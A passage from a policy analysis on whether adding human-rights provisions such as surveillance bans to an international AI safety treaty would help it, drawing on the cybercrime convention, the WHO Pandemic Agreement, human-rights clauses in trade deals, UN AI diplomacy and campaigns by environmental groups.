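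China and Russia have also proposed new offences for an additional protocol. China's list includes deliberately spreading false information with AI, and Russia's includes extremism, public disorder and offences about historical content. The European Union, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want any new offences to be narrow and supported by evidence of a gap in the law. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. States that kept these crimes out of the convention in 2024 may therefore have to win the same argument again. If an AI treaty allowed later protocols, states could use them to reopen its bargain in the same way.

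### Pathogen samples in exchange for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement links security to equity rather than to civil liberties. It includes a promise that poorer countries will get a share of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from the samples those countries provide. It places no requirements on a government's police or courts.

In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus, and in 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system that exchanges influenza samples for benefits such as vaccines. The new agreement would extend this exchange to other pathogens. The linkage is substantive in Haas's terms because manufacturers use the samples to make the vaccines.

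The World Health Assembly, where WHO's members vote, adopted the agreement in May 2025 as a legally binding instrument, according to WHO. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran. Developing countries had made benefit-sharing one of their main demands, so including it very likely helped win their support.

The United States had left the talks in January 2025, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO. He complained about the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American contributions, so his decision is poor evidence that the equity provisions caused the country to leave.

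Negotiators weakened some of the equity provisions to reach agreement. Manufacturers will share technology only on terms they accept. During a pandemic emergency, those that take part in the exchange of samples and benefits are to offer WHO a target of 20% of their production, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. But governments left the detailed rules for this exchange to an annex, which they planned to finish by May 2026.

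They missed that date. The new deadline is the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). (PABS stands for pathogen access and benefit-sharing.) Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 delegates were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and genetic databases should take part. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador said delegates had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

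States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The agreement's provisions on preventing and preparing for pandemics therefore bind nobody more than eighteen months after its adoption, although governments have settled their wording. This is the best evidence from the three negotiations for the hostage claim, that a dispute over one part of a package can hold up the rest. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects warned in September about the consequences of delay.

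The delay also protects the countries that provide samples, which would have lost much of their leverage over benefits if the agreement had entered into force without the annex. Linking provisions tightly can slow an agreement because it gives the weaker side something to withhold.

An AI agreement could copy this exchange by offering developing countries computing power or access to models in return for accepting safety rules. The Pandemic Agreement is much less informative about a surveillance ban. Sharing vaccines requires rich countries to give up money and some of their own supply, while a surveillance ban could reduce a government's control over its own population. Indonesia could also withhold something other countries urgently needed, and few of the countries that might demand a surveillance ban have similar leverage.

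### Human-rights clauses in trade agreements

Governments that accept a rights provision may still ignore it. Hafner-Burton's *Trading Human Rights* examines this problem and distinguishes two kinds of clause in trade agreements. A "hard" clause makes trade benefits depend on respect for human rights, as in the Cotonou Agreement, which lets the EU suspend benefits to countries in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. A "soft" clause only affirms human rights. The treaty of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa has one, and the organisation took no formal notice of political terror in Zimbabwe, a member.

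Hafner-Burton used data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002 to test whether belonging to an agreement with either kind of clause predicted less repression the following year. Her main measure was a five-point scale of political terror, based on Amnesty International's annual reports on killings, torture and detention without charge. A second measure filled gaps in the Amnesty data, and a third used Freedom House's civil liberties scores. She controlled for how repressive each state already was, how democratic and rich it was, and how much it traded.

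The table gives her estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number means less repression.

| Measure of repression | Hard clauses | Soft clauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political terror | −0.255 (0.12) | −0.265 (0.16) |
| Political terror, gaps filled | −0.273 (0.11) | −0.210 (0.15) |
| Civil liberties | −0.303 (0.11) | −0.197 (0.14) |

Only the estimates for hard clauses are statistically significant, and Hafner-Burton concludes that clauses need enforceable consequences to reduce repression. The study provides evidence that hard clauses are associated with less repression, but it does not show that soft clauses have no effect. On the main measure, the estimate for soft clauses is slightly larger than the one for hard clauses. It is not significant because it is less precise, probably in part because membership of agreements with soft clauses was only half as common in the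 data as membership of agreements with hard ones. On the other two measures, the estimates favor hard clauses, but the differences are small compared with the standard errors.

The improvements were also modest. Hafner-Burton estimates that an otherwise average state in the most repressive category had a 47% chance of still being there a year later if it belonged to no agreement with a hard clause, and a 40% chance if it belonged to one. States that improved usually moved by a single category.

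Ratifying the two main UN treaties on political rights and torture had no detectable effect. This is a point in favour of linkage, because a separate treaty against AI surveillance could be just as weak. But a bundled AI treaty would help only if a government that violated it lost something it valued.

#### How governments used the clauses

Rwanda is one of Hafner-Burton's clearest cases. The European Community had set aside 22 million ecus, its currency unit at the time, to help Rwanda rebuild after the 1994 genocide. Before the Community paid any of it, the Rwandan army cleared a refugee camp and violated the rights of many people there. The Community withheld the money until the government agreed in 1995 to prosecute those responsible.

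Pakistan passed a law against child labour while the European Commission was considering a ban on imports, and the threat alone was enough. Pakistan could do this without changing its mind about child labour, as long as it valued the trade more.

The clauses failed where the target preferred to lose the benefits rather than comply, or where the other side would not enforce them. Zimbabwe gave up the benefits, while in the cases of China and Russia, according to Hafner-Burton, the other side lacked the political resolve. Enforcement was selective elsewhere too. The United States gave Côte d'Ivoire trade benefits in return for small steps on workers' rights, while serious violations of civil and political rights continued.

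Wide membership was another obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization repeatedly failed to adopt even unenforceable standards on workers' rights, so enforceable clauses exist only in agreements with fewer members or in schemes that one rich partner controls.

#### Whether the clauses changed behaviour

A government that expects to violate human rights has good reason to avoid a hard clause. Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, argue that countries accept hard clauses when they already intend to comply, and that this explains Hafner-Burton's result. Using new data on agreements up to 2009, they matched countries that had accepted hard clauses with similar ones that had not, and found that the clauses had no effect on repression.

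Hafner-Burton had anticipated the objection. She found that repressive states were about as likely as others to join agreements with hard clauses, and that Amnesty reported frequent repression in 40% of the members. Her result also held in a test that allowed for states choosing their agreements selectively. But she found that democratic institutions made joining more likely, and Spilker and Böhmelt reply that democracies tend to respect human rights anyway.

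The two studies may also classify agreements differently. Spilker and Böhmelt contrast the EU's agreement with Chile, which has a hard clause, with its agreement with Egypt, which they say does not mention human rights. Hafner-Burton gives the EU's Mediterranean association agreements, which include Egypt's, as an example of hard clauses. The average effect of hard clauses is therefore uncertain, but the Rwandan and Pakistani cases are still good evidence that such clauses sometimes work.

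Governments joined these agreements for the trade and accepted the human-rights clause as a burden. If Spilker and Böhmelt are right, the governments it would have burdened most avoided it, so an enforceable surveillance ban would mostly attract governments that already do little of the surveillance it prohibits.

### Common features and weak evidence

In all four cases, governments accepted provisions they disliked when they wanted the rest of the agreement and expected those provisions to be little burden. The Soviet Union wanted its frontiers recognised and planned to ignore the human-rights text. Iran wanted electronic evidence and could interpret the safeguards under its own law. Pakistan wanted to keep its trade preferences, and a law against child labour was a small concession. This supports the idea that linkage works as an exchange, but only for rights provisions that are general,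 unenforceable or easy to meet.

Much of the added provisions' effect also depended on what governments and activists did after the main text was finished. The Helsinki provisions relied on the review meetings and on the dissidents who used the text. The Pandemic Agreement's equity provisions will have little effect until the annex is complete, and the trade clauses worked only when a rich partner was willing to withhold money.

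None of the negotiations clearly supports the fear that rights provisions weaken the security half of a package. At Helsinki, negotiators weakened both halves for separate reasons, and the cybercrime convention kept very broad police powers. The Pandemic Agreement was delayed, and delay could be as damaging for AI as weakened security provisions, because capabilities may change greatly in eighteen months.

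This evidence is weak because it comes from only three negotiations, all of which produced an agreed text. It leaves out any talks that collapsed over human rights, and any proposals that governments dropped before talks began because they expected a refusal. The failed attempts to add workers' rights to world trade rules suggest that such cases exist. To address this kind of gap, Poast searched for failed alliance talks, but nobody appears to have compiled a similar record for rights provisions in security agreements. The trade study has a larger sample, but it too covers only agreements that governments concluded.

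The added provisions also varied too much for the cases to confirm one another. The Helsinki Final Act included promises about families and travel, the cybercrime convention limited police cooperation, and the Pandemic Agreement covered vaccines. The Final Act was never legally binding, and neither the cybercrime convention nor the Pandemic Agreement is in force, so governments don't yet know how burdensome complying with them will be. No great power in any of these cases agreed to stop watching its own population and let outsiders check that it had.

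## Whether rights provisions bring in Global South governments

At Helsinki and in the cybercrime talks, governments accepted human-rights provisions they disliked because they wanted the rest of the agreement. Supporters of an AI bundle also expect the reverse, that some governments, mainly in the Global South, would accept catastrophic-risk prohibitions they care little about to get the rights provisions. This would work only if those governments are now missing from AI safety agreements, rights provisions are what would bring them in, and the agreement would work better with them.

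### Which agreements developing countries are missing from

In 2024 a United Nations advisory body compared the membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN system. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, identifies the seven countries as the G7 members in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026).

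These figures overstate the absence. According to a footnote in Digital Watch's *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, which nearly every country supported. Some of the seven initiatives also came from organisations that choose their own members, such as the G7 and the OECD, so many of the 118 countries had not refused to take part. The OECD does let non-members adhere to its AI principles, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay have done so.

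Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, give a fuller account of what these countries are missing. By the "Global Majority" they mean countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that others have pushed to the economic margins. They argue that Western governments and large companies write most of the rules and standards, and that other countries then have to adopt them although the rules often overlook their priorities. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 gives an idea of those priorities. It names four kinds of risk:

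- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies
- system-level risks, such as bias and poor data protection
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, which include misinformation, the loss of native knowledge, and efforts to undermine human rights and democracy

This list includes human rights but not loss of control. Proposals for safety treaties have the opposite emphasis. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which reviews these proposals, leaves out the labour market, the environment and global inequality because the proposals do not directly address them.

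Okolo and Raji also object to Global Majority governments joining as bystanders at meetings or as signatories to texts that others have already drafted. A surveillance ban that European governments added to a finished safety treaty would not address that objection.

No treaty on catastrophic AI risk exists, so there is no direct test of whether rights provisions would bring in Global South governments, and the closest evidence is limited. Kenya's leader signed the frontier-model statement that Finland published, which does not mention human rights. Five Latin American states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, a binding human-rights treaty on AI, but only one of them, Uruguay, has signed it. Neither case suggests that governments have stayed out of AI agreements because those agreements lacked rights provisions.

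### What governments agreed on at the UN Global Dialogue

Developing countries are well represented in the UN's AI process. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes them as new mechanisms for international cooperation. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the 40-expert panel when the Assembly approved it in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

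CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance* describes what different blocs wanted in the negotiation of the 2025 resolution. The Group of 77 asked for AI that would improve digital economies, education, health and public services, and for full inclusion in making the rules. China also stressed development and presented itself as a leader of the Global South, but it left no role for civil society. The European Union wanted to protect the panel's independence and to balance innovation with human rights. In this account, the pressure for human-rights protection came mainly from Europe. However, CIVICUS is an alliance of civil-society groups, so it has a stake in the matter. The members of the Group of 77 also differ greatly, even when they take a common position.

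The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists four themes, and UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging. They match up roughly as follows:

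| Theme | Where the co-chairs saw convergence |
| --- | --- |
| Opportunities and implications of AI | AI can serve sustainable development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, not just access |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit; closing them takes investment, cooperation and access to technology |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone; approaches should be inclusive and work together, and the UN is a good place to meet |
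| Human rights | Everyone must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular |

This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of rights provisions. Human rights have their own area of convergence, while the area closest to the safety theme is about cooperation and doesn't mention loss of control or any other catastrophe. If the co-chairs judged the delegations' views correctly, general language on human rights is easier for 163 delegations to accept than general language on catastrophic risk.

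But none of the four areas mentions surveillance, social scoring or a prohibition of any kind. The only specific rights concern is the protection of children. A ban on uses that harm children may well have the widest appeal of any use ban, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by proposing a child-safety pledge. However, a ban on AI-generated child abuse material would place no obligations on a government's own security services.

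The development areas are much more concrete, covering what poorer countries lack and what would help them. Guterres also called for "locked-in access" to AI for developing countries. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) praises India's AI summit, the first in the Global South, for drawing attention to shared resources and the digital divide. The South Centre is an organisation of developing countries, so its choice of topics is some evidence of what those countries want.

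The areas of convergence are the co-chairs' interpretation of two days of talks, and no government has negotiated or signed them. Civil-society groups interpreted the meeting somewhat differently, and Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asks the organisers to base future discussions on international human-rights standards.

### Surveillance at the Human Rights Council

The UN Human Rights Council is a good place to check whether many developing countries want a surveillance ban. African, Asia-Pacific, and Latin American and Caribbean states hold 34 of its 47 seats, so they could pass a strong text without Western votes.

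The session that ended in early October 2026 focused on AI, according to a Swiss government statement in Ziegler's *The impact of AI on human rights* (2026). It opened with Volker Türk's call for red lines. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that countries arrived with competing proposals for governing AI.

The Council adopted a new resolution on AI and human rights. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a statement by civil-society groups, welcomes its passages on economic, social and cultural rights, environmental harm, the uneven adoption of AI across countries, and the concentration of the wealth it creates. The groups regret that the text does not adequately address AI-enabled surveillance or freedom of assembly and association. The resolution is therefore stronger on rights that support a claim to development than on rights that restrain the police.

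Developing countries were not solely to blame for the resolution's mild text. Several Western governments also use facial recognition in policing and would have had their own reasons to prefer mild wording. Still, developing countries were numerous enough to demand more, and the resolution did not satisfy the groups campaigning on surveillance.

China had an easier time with a resolution on accessibility, which it proposed on behalf of 47 countries. People's Daily Online's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026) reports that the Council adopted it by consensus. The resolution covers ageing populations and the opportunities and challenges of new technologies, including AI. A government can support equal access for older and disabled people without giving up any power over its critics.

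Leaders' speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026 had a similar emphasis, at least according to the summary by the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman. He counted 128 delegations that spoke about AI, up from five four years earlier, and said this was more than had spoken about climate change or human rights. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), he concluded that AI governance must be inclusive, attend to developing countries' needs and "prevent a new divide". The count is good evidence that governments now care about AI, but it cannot show which provisions they would accept, since a leader can mention AI in a speech without committing to anything.

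### Developing countries that restrict surveillance and those that practise it

Some developing countries have led on AI and human rights. Brazil and Morocco were among the six states that sponsored the Human Rights Council's 2023 resolution on new technologies, which Global Partners Digital (2023) describes as newly focused on AI. Okolo and Raji describe AI bills in Brazil, Chile and Mexico that sort systems by risk. The highest category is "excessive" in Brazil's bill and "unacceptable" in the other two. About 38 of Africa's 55 countries have data-protection laws that cover automated processing.

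Other governments, or other parts of the same governments, run systems that a surveillance ban might cover. After protests in November 2020, Uganda's police said they had used facial recognition on their Huawei-supplied camera network to find suspects. The same year, India's home minister told parliament that police had identified more than 1,100 people with facial recognition after riots in Delhi. São Paulo's city government runs a large network of facial-recognition cameras, although Brazil has been a leading sponsor of rights texts on AI.

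All of these countries belong to UNESCO, whose members rejected AI for mass surveillance in 2021, so support for such a statement is very weak evidence that a government would accept a binding ban. Governments can also disagree about what counts as mass surveillance. A police force that searches recorded footage for named suspects, for example, would probably deny that it conducts mass surveillance.

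Southeast Asian governments have taken a more permissive approach. Their joint 2024 guide has three levels of risk and requires human control rather than a ban even at the highest level, according to Okolo and Raji.

Developing countries do not vote together on AI either. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution with 79 votes in favour. The Group of 77 now has 134 members, so at least 55 of them did not vote for it. EconoTimes reports that Cuba said developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Paraguay voted against. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027.

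Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, trace such differences to an unequal world structure. Infrastructure, capital and AI models are concentrated in a few countries and firms, and other countries' regulations put pressure on states that had no part in writing them. Cai and Guan sort developing countries into types, one of which covers states like those of the Pacific and the Caribbean. India has an AI industry to protect and a large surveillance system to defend, while a small island state may have neither, so the same surveillance article would mean quite different things to them.

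### How twenty jurisdictions regulate general-purpose AI

Domestic rules are better evidence than speeches, because a government has to bear their consequences. Schwab and colleagues recorded every provision they could find on systemic-risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and serious-incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions up to 30 July 2026. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no provisions in one of these areas.

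Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were binding. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. No jurisdiction outside the European Union placed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

The prohibitions restricted what people do with a system nearly four times as often as they restricted what the system can do. This supports the idea that governments outside the United States and China find use bans more natural than capability bans. These governments have more practice writing use bans and could include them in a treaty with less change to their own law.

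However, the ratio may reflect these governments' limited power more than their preferences. As Schwab and colleagues point out, they have to regulate models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax. They can regulate a local police force or bank that uses a model, but not the laboratory that trained it. Such a government might ban only certain uses at home and still want a treaty to limit capabilities, because it cannot limit them alone.

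The mapping's sample also differs from the Global South. Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still have influence through their markets, regional standing or regulation. That definition includes the European Union as well as Kenya and Nigeria, and it would also include rich countries such as France and Canada, whose developers fall below the study's threshold for frontier models. The poorest countries, which have little regulation of any kind, hardly fit it. The four-to-one ratio therefore describes a mixed group and may be quite different for its African or Latin American members.

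Those members are not necessarily reluctant to regulate AI. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample. But Schwab and colleagues also note that much national AI policy aims to secure a fair share of the benefits through computing power, skills, local languages and industry, and that many governments find this the more pressing concern.

A broader index shows a similar pattern. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that 53% of the countries it covers have frameworks for retraining workers in response to AI, while 29% have frameworks to protect workers' rights. These figures include rich countries, so poor countries are not alone in favoring skills over rights.

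### Development benefits as an alternative to use bans

In the four-party example, the developing bloc D accepts the catastrophic-risk prohibitions C only to get the use bans U. Suppose the frontier powers F1 and F2 and the rights-minded bloc R instead offer D a development package K of computing power, training and access to models. K lowers the payoffs of F1, F2 and R by 1 each and raises D's by 3.

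| Agreement | F1 | F2 | R | D | Who joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C alone | +4 | +3 | +2 | −1 | F1, F2, R |
| C and U | +2 | −2 | +6 | +1 | F1, R, D |
| C and U at strength 0.6 | +2.8 | 0 | +4.4 | +0.2 | All four |
| C and K | +3 | +2 | +1 | +2 | All four |
| C, K and U at strength 0.4 | +2.2 | 0 | +2.6 | +2.8 | All four |

With C and K, all four parties join without any use bans. D does better than it would with a full surveillance ban, and F2 no longer has a reason to leave.

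R is the only party that would rather have C with the strongest ban F2 will tolerate than C with K. R could ask for a weak ban in addition to K, but because F2 has already given up 1 for K, it would now accept a strength of at most 0.4 instead of 0.6. D would not insist on even that much. Without K, D needed a ban of at least 0.5, which kept the frontier powers from weakening U below that level. Development benefits remove that protection, so rights-minded governments could lose an ally by offering them.

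K has a further advantage if developing countries disagree about surveillance. Suppose half of D runs large camera networks and loses 2 from U instead of gaining 2. That half would get −3 from C and U combined, and would refuse. Both halves would get +2 from C and K combined.

These numbers are invented and may understate how hard K is to supply. Chips that help a country's hospitals can also train models, so generous access to computing power could spread the capabilities that C is meant to limit. The donors could reduce this risk by offering supervised use of data centres they control, but a government that wants independence from foreign companies would value this less. Okolo and Raji treat dependence on such companies as one of the main problems. The co-chairs' phrase about building "capacity, not access alone" also suggests that a subscription to someone else's model would not be enough.

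Making C less burdensome might also bring D in. Many proposals regulate any model trained with more than a certain number of computing operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with roughly 3 × 10²³, so the lowest threshold would cover models trained with about 1/300 as much computation, including work at many universities. A threshold of 10²⁵ or above would leave most developing countries with little to license or inspect. If C then placed no burden on D, D would not need U or K to join.

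### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Most existing UN texts either combine human rights with development or require little of governments. The General Assembly's first AI resolution of 2024, which the United States led, combined safe AI, sustainable development and human rights. More than 120 other states backed it, and it passed without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). Later that year, the United States supported a resolution led by China on the growing gap in AI between rich and poor countries (Oneindia, *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*). Both resolutions committed governments to almost nothing, so their popularity does not show whether rights or development would persuade any government to accept a binding prohibition.

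Researchers could learn more from which governments join a binding agreement. If rights provisions attract governments, those that already restrict surveillance at home should join first, because they would have little to change and would gain protection from systems based abroad. If development benefits attract them, countries with little computing power should join regardless of their record on rights. Researchers would have to allow for income, since richer developing countries may be more likely to have both surveillance laws and data centres.

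Negotiations could supply evidence sooner. A chair short of time will eventually propose deleting something. If delegates from Ghana or Bangladesh defend the surveillance article and give up the computing fund, they care more about rights, but if they do the opposite, development is the better explanation. Recorded votes on single articles would be especially useful. The cybercrime vote on the general human-rights clause is the best evidence so far that some developing countries will defend rights language when another government tries to remove it. The Pandemic Agreement is the best evidence for the development explanation, because developing countries have let the whole treaty wait while they negotiate over vaccines and other benefits.

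Governments' statements about each other's wishes are less reliable. In the example, R gains from telling the frontier powers that D will join only for a surveillance ban, and the frontier powers gain from saying that D cares only about development. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) identifies differences in development and in governance priorities as obstacles to cooperation, and includes equal access to AI in a safety framework. The diagnosis is reasonable, but the report comes from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, and closely resembles Beijing's position.

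Both explanations may also be incomplete, because some governments may want a part in the drafting more than they want any particular article. Zambia abstained over funding to attend a meeting, and Okolo and Raji's central complaint is about who writes the rules. If so, organisers could win these governments over fairly cheaply by paying for delegations and inviting them before a draft exists, and it would be a mistake to credit the final text's rights or development provisions for their support.

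### What wide membership would add

F1, F2 and R each get 1 less from C and K together than from C alone, so they would accept K only if D's membership were worth at least 1 to each of them. Likewise, they would make a concession on U only if D's membership were worth at least what they gave up.

One reason to want developing countries in a treaty is that AI developers could move to countries outside it. Chesterman warns that companies tend to look for more permissive jurisdictions, and a single safe haven could undo a prohibition on dangerous training. Few developing countries could currently offer one, because frontier training requires huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of power. Okolo and Raji cite a figure that puts almost half of the world's data centres in the United States alone. It is therefore much more important for a treaty to include the handful of developing countries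 that could host such a project than the other hundred. That handful should grow, though, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability.

Countries without frontier data centres could still matter in an emergency, because a system that copied itself onto rented servers might end up in any country with a commercial data centre. Shutting it down would require the help of the local authorities. Those countries would need a contact point and a legal power to act, which is a small obligation compared with those in a full treaty.

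Verification is another reason to include Global South governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* argues that checking compliance will probably take international cooperation because the AI hardware supply chain is global. Malaysia, for example, packages and tests a substantial share of the world's chips, so its help would be useful to inspectors counting them. Again, this reason applies to certain countries rather than to the Global South as a whole.

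Votes are the one contribution for which the number of governments matters more than their location. The Group of 77 has more than two-thirds of the seats in the General Assembly. A united bloc could pass a resolution opening treaty negotiations over the objections of every rich country, or block such a resolution. A resolution could therefore lose votes by including a surveillance ban that split the bloc, even if Brazil or Chile strongly supported the ban. Development benefits would be a safer way to win votes, though the divided vote in November 2026 shows that even a text about development can split the bloc.

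The use bans themselves are different, because they protect people in any state that complies. For anyone who values a surveillance ban for its own sake, the governments most worth recruiting are those that would have to give up the most surveillance, but rights provisions are least likely to attract them.

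## Whether rights provisions win civil-society support and legitimacy

Rights provisions could strengthen an AI agreement even if no additional governments joined because of them. Campaign groups might work hard for a treaty that banned mass surveillance but ignore one that dealt only with self-replicating AI systems. The public might also be more willing to accept the authority of an agreement that included rights provisions.

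### What legitimacy means

Political scientists say an agreement has sociological legitimacy if the people and governments it affects accept its authority, which a survey can measure. It has normative legitimacy if they have good reason to accept its authority, which is a matter for argument. Those reasons may concern how governments made the agreement, such as who took part in the drafting, or what it does, such as whether it protects people's lives and respects their rights.

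An agreement can give people good reason to accept it without being popular, and the reverse is also possible. If the United States and China secretly agreed on limits that prevented uncontrolled self-replication by AI systems, other countries would have a strong reason to respect those limits, which protect them too, but many would resent having had no say. If a treaty contained a strongly worded chapter on surveillance that no government intended to apply, campaigners might wrongly welcome it. Rights provisions can therefore make an agreement more popular without giving anyone a better reason to accept it.

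An agreement's popularity still matters in practice because no world government can enforce a treaty. If officials consider an agreement fair, they are more likely to help when a dangerous system is found on a server in their country, and a new government is more likely to keep its predecessor's promise. But a leading AI power deciding whether to stop a training run will probably care much more about its rival's actions than about foreign opinion.

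The normative case, like the case for substantive linkage, is stronger for privacy limits on the treaty's own monitoring than for a ban on social scoring. Such a ban might do a great deal of good, but leaving it out would not make a treaty on AI and bioweapons illegitimate, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention is legitimate without a ban on torture.

### How campaign groups could turn support into results

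Campaign groups can get governments to consider a prohibition before negotiations start. They document a harm, propose wording and look for a government willing to sponsor it. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* report six workshops in five countries within six months, and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They have not yet found a government that will put forward a treaty text.

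The launch announcement from the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) stressed that its signatories included leaders in human rights and diplomacy as well as AI scientists. Paradigm Initiative, an African digital-rights group, signed. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch are not on the list, although the campaign's examples include mass surveillance. Their absence may be unrelated to the call's contents, since large organisations often prefer to run their own campaigns, but it suggests that a few rights examples do not automatically attract the best-known rights groups.

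After governments sign a treaty, civil-society groups can press parliaments to ratify it. They testify at hearings, write joint letters and give legislators a reason to vote for something they would otherwise ignore. Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* describes an American example. In May 2007 the Bush administration agreed with congressional Democrats to include seven environmental treaties in future trade deals. Congress passed a trade agreement with Peru that November, and Democrats and environmentalists praised it as a win for labour and the environment. Pairing a surveillance ban with limits on AI self-replication might similarly attract legislators who have little interest in self-replication, though it could lose others who are close to the police. The pairing would help much less in countries where groups cannot lobby freely.

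Once a treaty is in force, groups can report violations. Governments can look for violations themselves through regular inspections, which political scientists compare to police patrols, or wait for outsiders to raise a "fire alarm". Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, anyone can complain to the US government about labour conditions at a Mexican factory. Lee cites a survey in which only 35% of workers in Mexico knew this procedure existed. Even after learning about it, only about half said they would be comfortable using it.

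Civil-society support would do much more to enforce an AI treaty's surveillance articles than its articles on self-replication, unless the treaty also protected whistleblowers at AI companies. Residents can photograph cameras, and journalists can track down police contracts, but a banned training run takes place inside a data centre, where the most likely witnesses are the company's own staff.

### Environmental groups and American trade deals

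American environmental groups are the best available comparison for these campaigns. Since the 1990s, US governments have added environmental clauses to trade agreements partly to win such groups over. Lee set out to explain why some groups supported the agreements while others kept opposing them, although the clauses were the same for everyone.

The study covers 32 groups and ten negotiations from 2002 to 2023. Each of its 2,336 observations is one group's position on one negotiation in one year. Two coders read letters, statements and news articles. They counted specific demands that negotiators could meet as support, and calls for a complete overhaul of the trade system as opposition. Groups usually took no position, expressing support in 4.3% of the observations and opposition in 5.5%.

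Groups were more likely to support an agreement if they had formal ties, such as observer status, to many intergovernmental environmental bodies. The table gives the predicted probabilities with other factors held at their averages.

| Ties to intergovernmental bodies | Support | Opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.7% | 8.7% |
| Five (about the average) | about 7% | 7.2% |
| 55 (the maximum) | 50.5% | 2% |

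Very few groups have close to 55 ties, so the jump to 50.5% is not typical. Between no ties and the average number, support rises by little more than one percentage point. The result for support did not depend on any single group, but the result for opposition reversed when Lee removed the Sierra Club. The figures also don't establish that the ties cause the support, because groups that like working through official channels may both seek observer status and be more willing to bargain over trade.

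Groups were also more supportive when more of an agreement's environmental provisions dealt with enforcement. They were more likely to oppose an agreement when they had many partners outside the environmental movement, perhaps because supporting it would have upset those partners. Digital-rights groups often work in broad coalitions with labour, women's and development organisations, so they may be hard to win over to an AI agreement with a single article on surveillance.

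#### Illegal timber from Peru

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a conservation group, was cautiously optimistic about environmental clauses in trade deals. The trade agreement with Peru let the United States investigate shipments of illegal timber and impose penalties. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, requires export permits for some kinds of wood, and EIA compared these permits with reports by Peruvian forest inspectors. In 2012 it identified 200 logging concessions with problems such as false inventories. In a third of cases, timber exported to the United States came from sites where inspectors had found no legal logging.

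American trade officials still declined to order audits. The committee that oversees CITES continued to question Peru, and in early 2016 the United States asked Peru to verify a shipment for the first time since the agreement took effect seven years earlier. Lee acknowledges that it is hard to prove the committee's pressure caused the request.

The Sierra Club also campaigned against illegal logging, but it had fewer ties to intergovernmental bodies and doubted that Washington would enforce the clauses. In 2009 it called them "less prescriptive and more aspirational". Its doubts were reasonable, given how long the first request for verification took in Peru. The club and the United Steelworkers, allies since 2006, instead pushed for import duties on subsidised Indonesian paper.

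#### How far the comparison applies to AI

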